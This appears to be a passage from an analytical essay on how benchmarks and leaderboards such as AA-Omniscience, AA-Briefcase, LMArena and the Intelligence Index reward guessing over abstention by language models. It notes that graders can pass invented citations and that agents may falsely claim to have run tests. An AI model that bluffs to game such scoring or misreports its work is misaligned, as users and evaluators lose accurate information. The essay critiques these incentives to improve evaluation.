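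Under accuracy scoring, a needless refusal can lower a model's score but never raise it. An error penalty changes this, because a refusal scores 0 and a wrong answer scores below 0. Suppose each wrong answer loses one point, and a filter blocks 8 of every 100 questions, of which the model would have got two right and six wrong. The filter raises the model's net score by 4 points, even though it doesn't assess what the model knows. A maintainer who wants to measure how well the model judges its own knowledge has to report filtered questions separately.

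Graders can reward bluffs that they cannot check. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, as much as AA-Omniscience. Language models grade part of the work against a checklist, but they see only the finished documents, not the source files. They are told to judge citations on whether they are "present, specific, and well-formed". An invented citation in the right format could therefore pass, while an honest statement that no source exists might fail an item that requires a citation.

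The rule exists because projects can include thousands of source files, and a grader that failed every citation it could not open would also penalize honest work. Harvey's legal benchmark shows that checking the files is possible, but that benchmark is not part of the index.

### When an agent should stop

Abstention is easy to define for a question about a birthday but much harder to define for a programming task. An agent might write half of the code, leave a comment about the rest, ask for a missing file, or stop before it changes anything. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, gives credit only if every automatic check passes, so incomplete work with an honest note scores the same as broken work that the agent describes as finished.

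There is also less reason to discourage failed attempts in programming. When it launched AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts that might not work are useful elsewhere, such as when coding new features. Failed attempts do harm when nobody tests the code, or when the agent falsely claims to have run a test.

Some tests for agents include a way to give up. In AA-Briefcase, an agent can submit a reason why the task is impossible, but the instructions tell it not to use this option "to escape difficulty". The option covers cases such as a missing input file, but not those where the agent could produce an answer but has good reason to think the answer would be wrong.

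AutomationBench-AA, which has agents carry out tasks in simulated business software, comes closer to penalizing errors. An agent's score is the share of its objectives that it completes, but it gets 0 if it breaks a rule, for example by changing something it should have left alone. If an agent has completed half of its objectives, and its next action would complete another tenth but might break a rule, it risks a score of 0.5 to reach 0.6. The action is worth taking only if the chance of breaking the rule is below 1 in 6. An agent that has completed no objectives already scores 0, so even a 90% risk is worth taking. Giving a score below zero for breaking a rule would fix this.

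### Leaderboards decided by votes

On LMArena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models, read both replies and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. It has no scoring rule to change, because each voter decides what counts as a good answer. Voters often can't tell whether a reply is true, and people in the experiments by Nahar and colleagues were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, so a model that declines to answer when unsure is likely to lose some of these votes.

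A small bias among voters is enough to affect the ratings. Suppose two models are equally good on nine questions in ten, and neither knows the answer to the tenth. On that question, one model guesses, the other abstains, and voters choose the guess 80% of the time. If the models split the votes on the other nine evenly, the guesser wins 53% of all contests. On the usual chess scale, where a 400-point lead means winning ten games for every one lost, this gives the guesser a lead of about 21 points.

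VentureBeat noted in January 2026 that Gemini 3 was at the top of many of LMArena's rankings. At the time, Gemini 3 Pro had one of the higher hallucination rates among leading models. Its readiness to answer did not keep it from the top, but the rankings don't show that voters rewarded its guesses, because it was also the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience.

The site could show voters a fact-check before they choose, or exclude questions on which a reply contains a proven falsehood. Either would take time and change what the votes measure. Rankings that use language models as voters have a similar weakness if the models are given only the two replies. In AA-Briefcase, models compare submissions for depth of analysis and professional presentation, which a well-written fabrication can also have.

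### What the Intelligence Index rewards

Kalai and colleagues, citing Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, noted that hallucination tests rarely reach leaderboards. At least one prominent ranking now includes such a test. Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index in January 2026. The Intelligence Index counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately instead of using the net score, and it subtracts the hallucination rate from 100% so that a higher figure is better.

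| Index version | In use | Weight of accuracy | Weight of avoiding hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | September to December 2025 | – | – |
| 4.0 | January to June 2026 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4.1 | June to September 2026 | 8% | 4% |
| 4.2 and 4.3 | September to October 2026 | 10% | 5% |
| 5.0 | Since October 2026 | 10% | 5% |

These weights are large enough to affect the ranking when the top scores are close. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 had 50 points on the index, Claude Opus 4.5 had 49 and Gemini 3 Pro had 48. If Gemini 3 Pro had kept its accuracy and cut its hallucination rate from 88% to 50%, it would have gained 2.4 points and drawn level with GPT-5.2.

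The consistency check would also raise Gemini 3 Pro's index score under the current weights. On SimpleQA it lowered the model's accuracy by 10 points and cut the share of missed questions that the model answered wrongly, instead of declining to answer, from about 97% to 23%. With the same effect on AA-Omniscience, the model would lose 1 index point for accuracy and gain 3.7 for restraint. Even if it also lost 10 points of accuracy on HLE-Diamond, the cleaned version of Humanity's Last Exam, its index score would still rise by 1.7 points.

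Other changes can easily hide gains of this size. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the graders for three tests and updated a fourth, which raised the index score of one model, Muse Spark 1.2, by 2.7 points. Under the index's weights at the time, cutting a model's hallucination rate by 40 points would have added only 1.6 points.

The formula also has a flaw. The net score makes answering worthwhile above a confidence of 50% for every model. In the index, the threshold depends on how well the model is already doing. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly, h is the hallucination rate, and the two weights are w₁ for accuracy and w₂ for avoiding hallucination, one more attempt raises the index on average when the chance of being right is above

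> w₂ / (w₁(1 − c) + w₂(1 − h))

The next table applies this to three sets of results. The last set is close to those of Claude Fable 5.2.

| Right / wrong / abstained, per 100 | Threshold, net score | Threshold, index 4.0 | Threshold, index 4.1 to 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 20 / 60 | 50% | 65% | 43% |
| 50 / 25 / 25 | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| 79 / 12 / 9 | 50% | above 100% | above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means that the model would lose index points even if it replaced an abstention with a right answer. If the third model did this once per hundred questions, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy. But its 12 errors would be divided by 20 missed questions instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, and it would lose 0.14 points for that. The net loss is tiny, but the index should not penalise a correct answer at all.

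A model that refuses every question gets full marks for avoiding hallucination. Under version 4.0, a program that always said "I don't know" would have received 6.25 index points from AA-Omniscience. Gemini 3 Pro, with an accuracy of 56% and a hallucination rate of 91% in March, received about 4.1. Under the later weights, the same program would now get 5 points, and a model with Gemini 3 Pro's results would get about 6.

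Artificial Analysis could remove both problems by counting wrong answers as a share of all questions. With the current weights of 10% and 5%, the confidence threshold would be 33% for every model. A higher weight for errors would raise the threshold.

Other changes to the index have done less to encourage abstention. Of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed in 2025, Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro in January 2026, GPQA in September and Humanity's Last Exam in October, without first rewriting any of them to credit abstention. It dropped MMLU-Pro because the benchmark had become too easy, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 90%. HLE-Diamond, which replaced the full exam, still gives a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance.

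This turnover weakens one part of the proposal to revise existing benchmarks. A test that maintainers will retire within two years may not be worth rewriting. New tests can include abstentions from the start, since their scores don't have to stay comparable with earlier ones, but so far most have not. Of the nine tests in version 5.0 of the index, only AA-Omniscience explicitly rewards a model for declining a question because it does not know the answer, and that reward accounts for 5% of the total.

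### Courts and customers

When a language model's false answer leads to a fine or damages, someone other than the developer often pays. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim.

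In these three cases, a user paid in one and a business that deployed a chatbot paid in another, but no developer paid. These North American cases don't settle the law, and courts elsewhere may hold developers responsible. But if a warning is enough to protect developers from liability, they have a cheaper defence than retraining their models.

Liability can still affect developers through their customers. Suppose an unchecked citation saves a law firm $50 of work if it is right and costs a $5,000 fine if it is invented. The error penalty is then 100 and the confidence threshold is 99%, before counting any damage to the firm's reputation. The net score uses a threshold of 50%, so a firm that chose its software by that score could end up with a model that guesses far too often for its needs.

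Specialist buyers have already influenced Harvey's benchmark, which includes a hallucination check that came out of studies with legal professionals. VentureBeat says corporate buyers and developers both watch the Intelligence Index closely, so the weight it gives to hallucination may affect sales.

A US executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that meet certain principles, including acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The order did not set a test or a threshold. Guidance published in 2024 by NIST, the US standards agency, lists confabulation among twelve risks of generative AI, but the guidance is voluntary.

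A buyer can be more specific than either document. A hospital could take 500 of its own questions, set a penalty for wrong answers, and ask each supplier to report how many questions its model answers and how many of those answers are right. Suppliers would then compete under the hospital's penalty, even if every public leaderboard still counted only accuracy.
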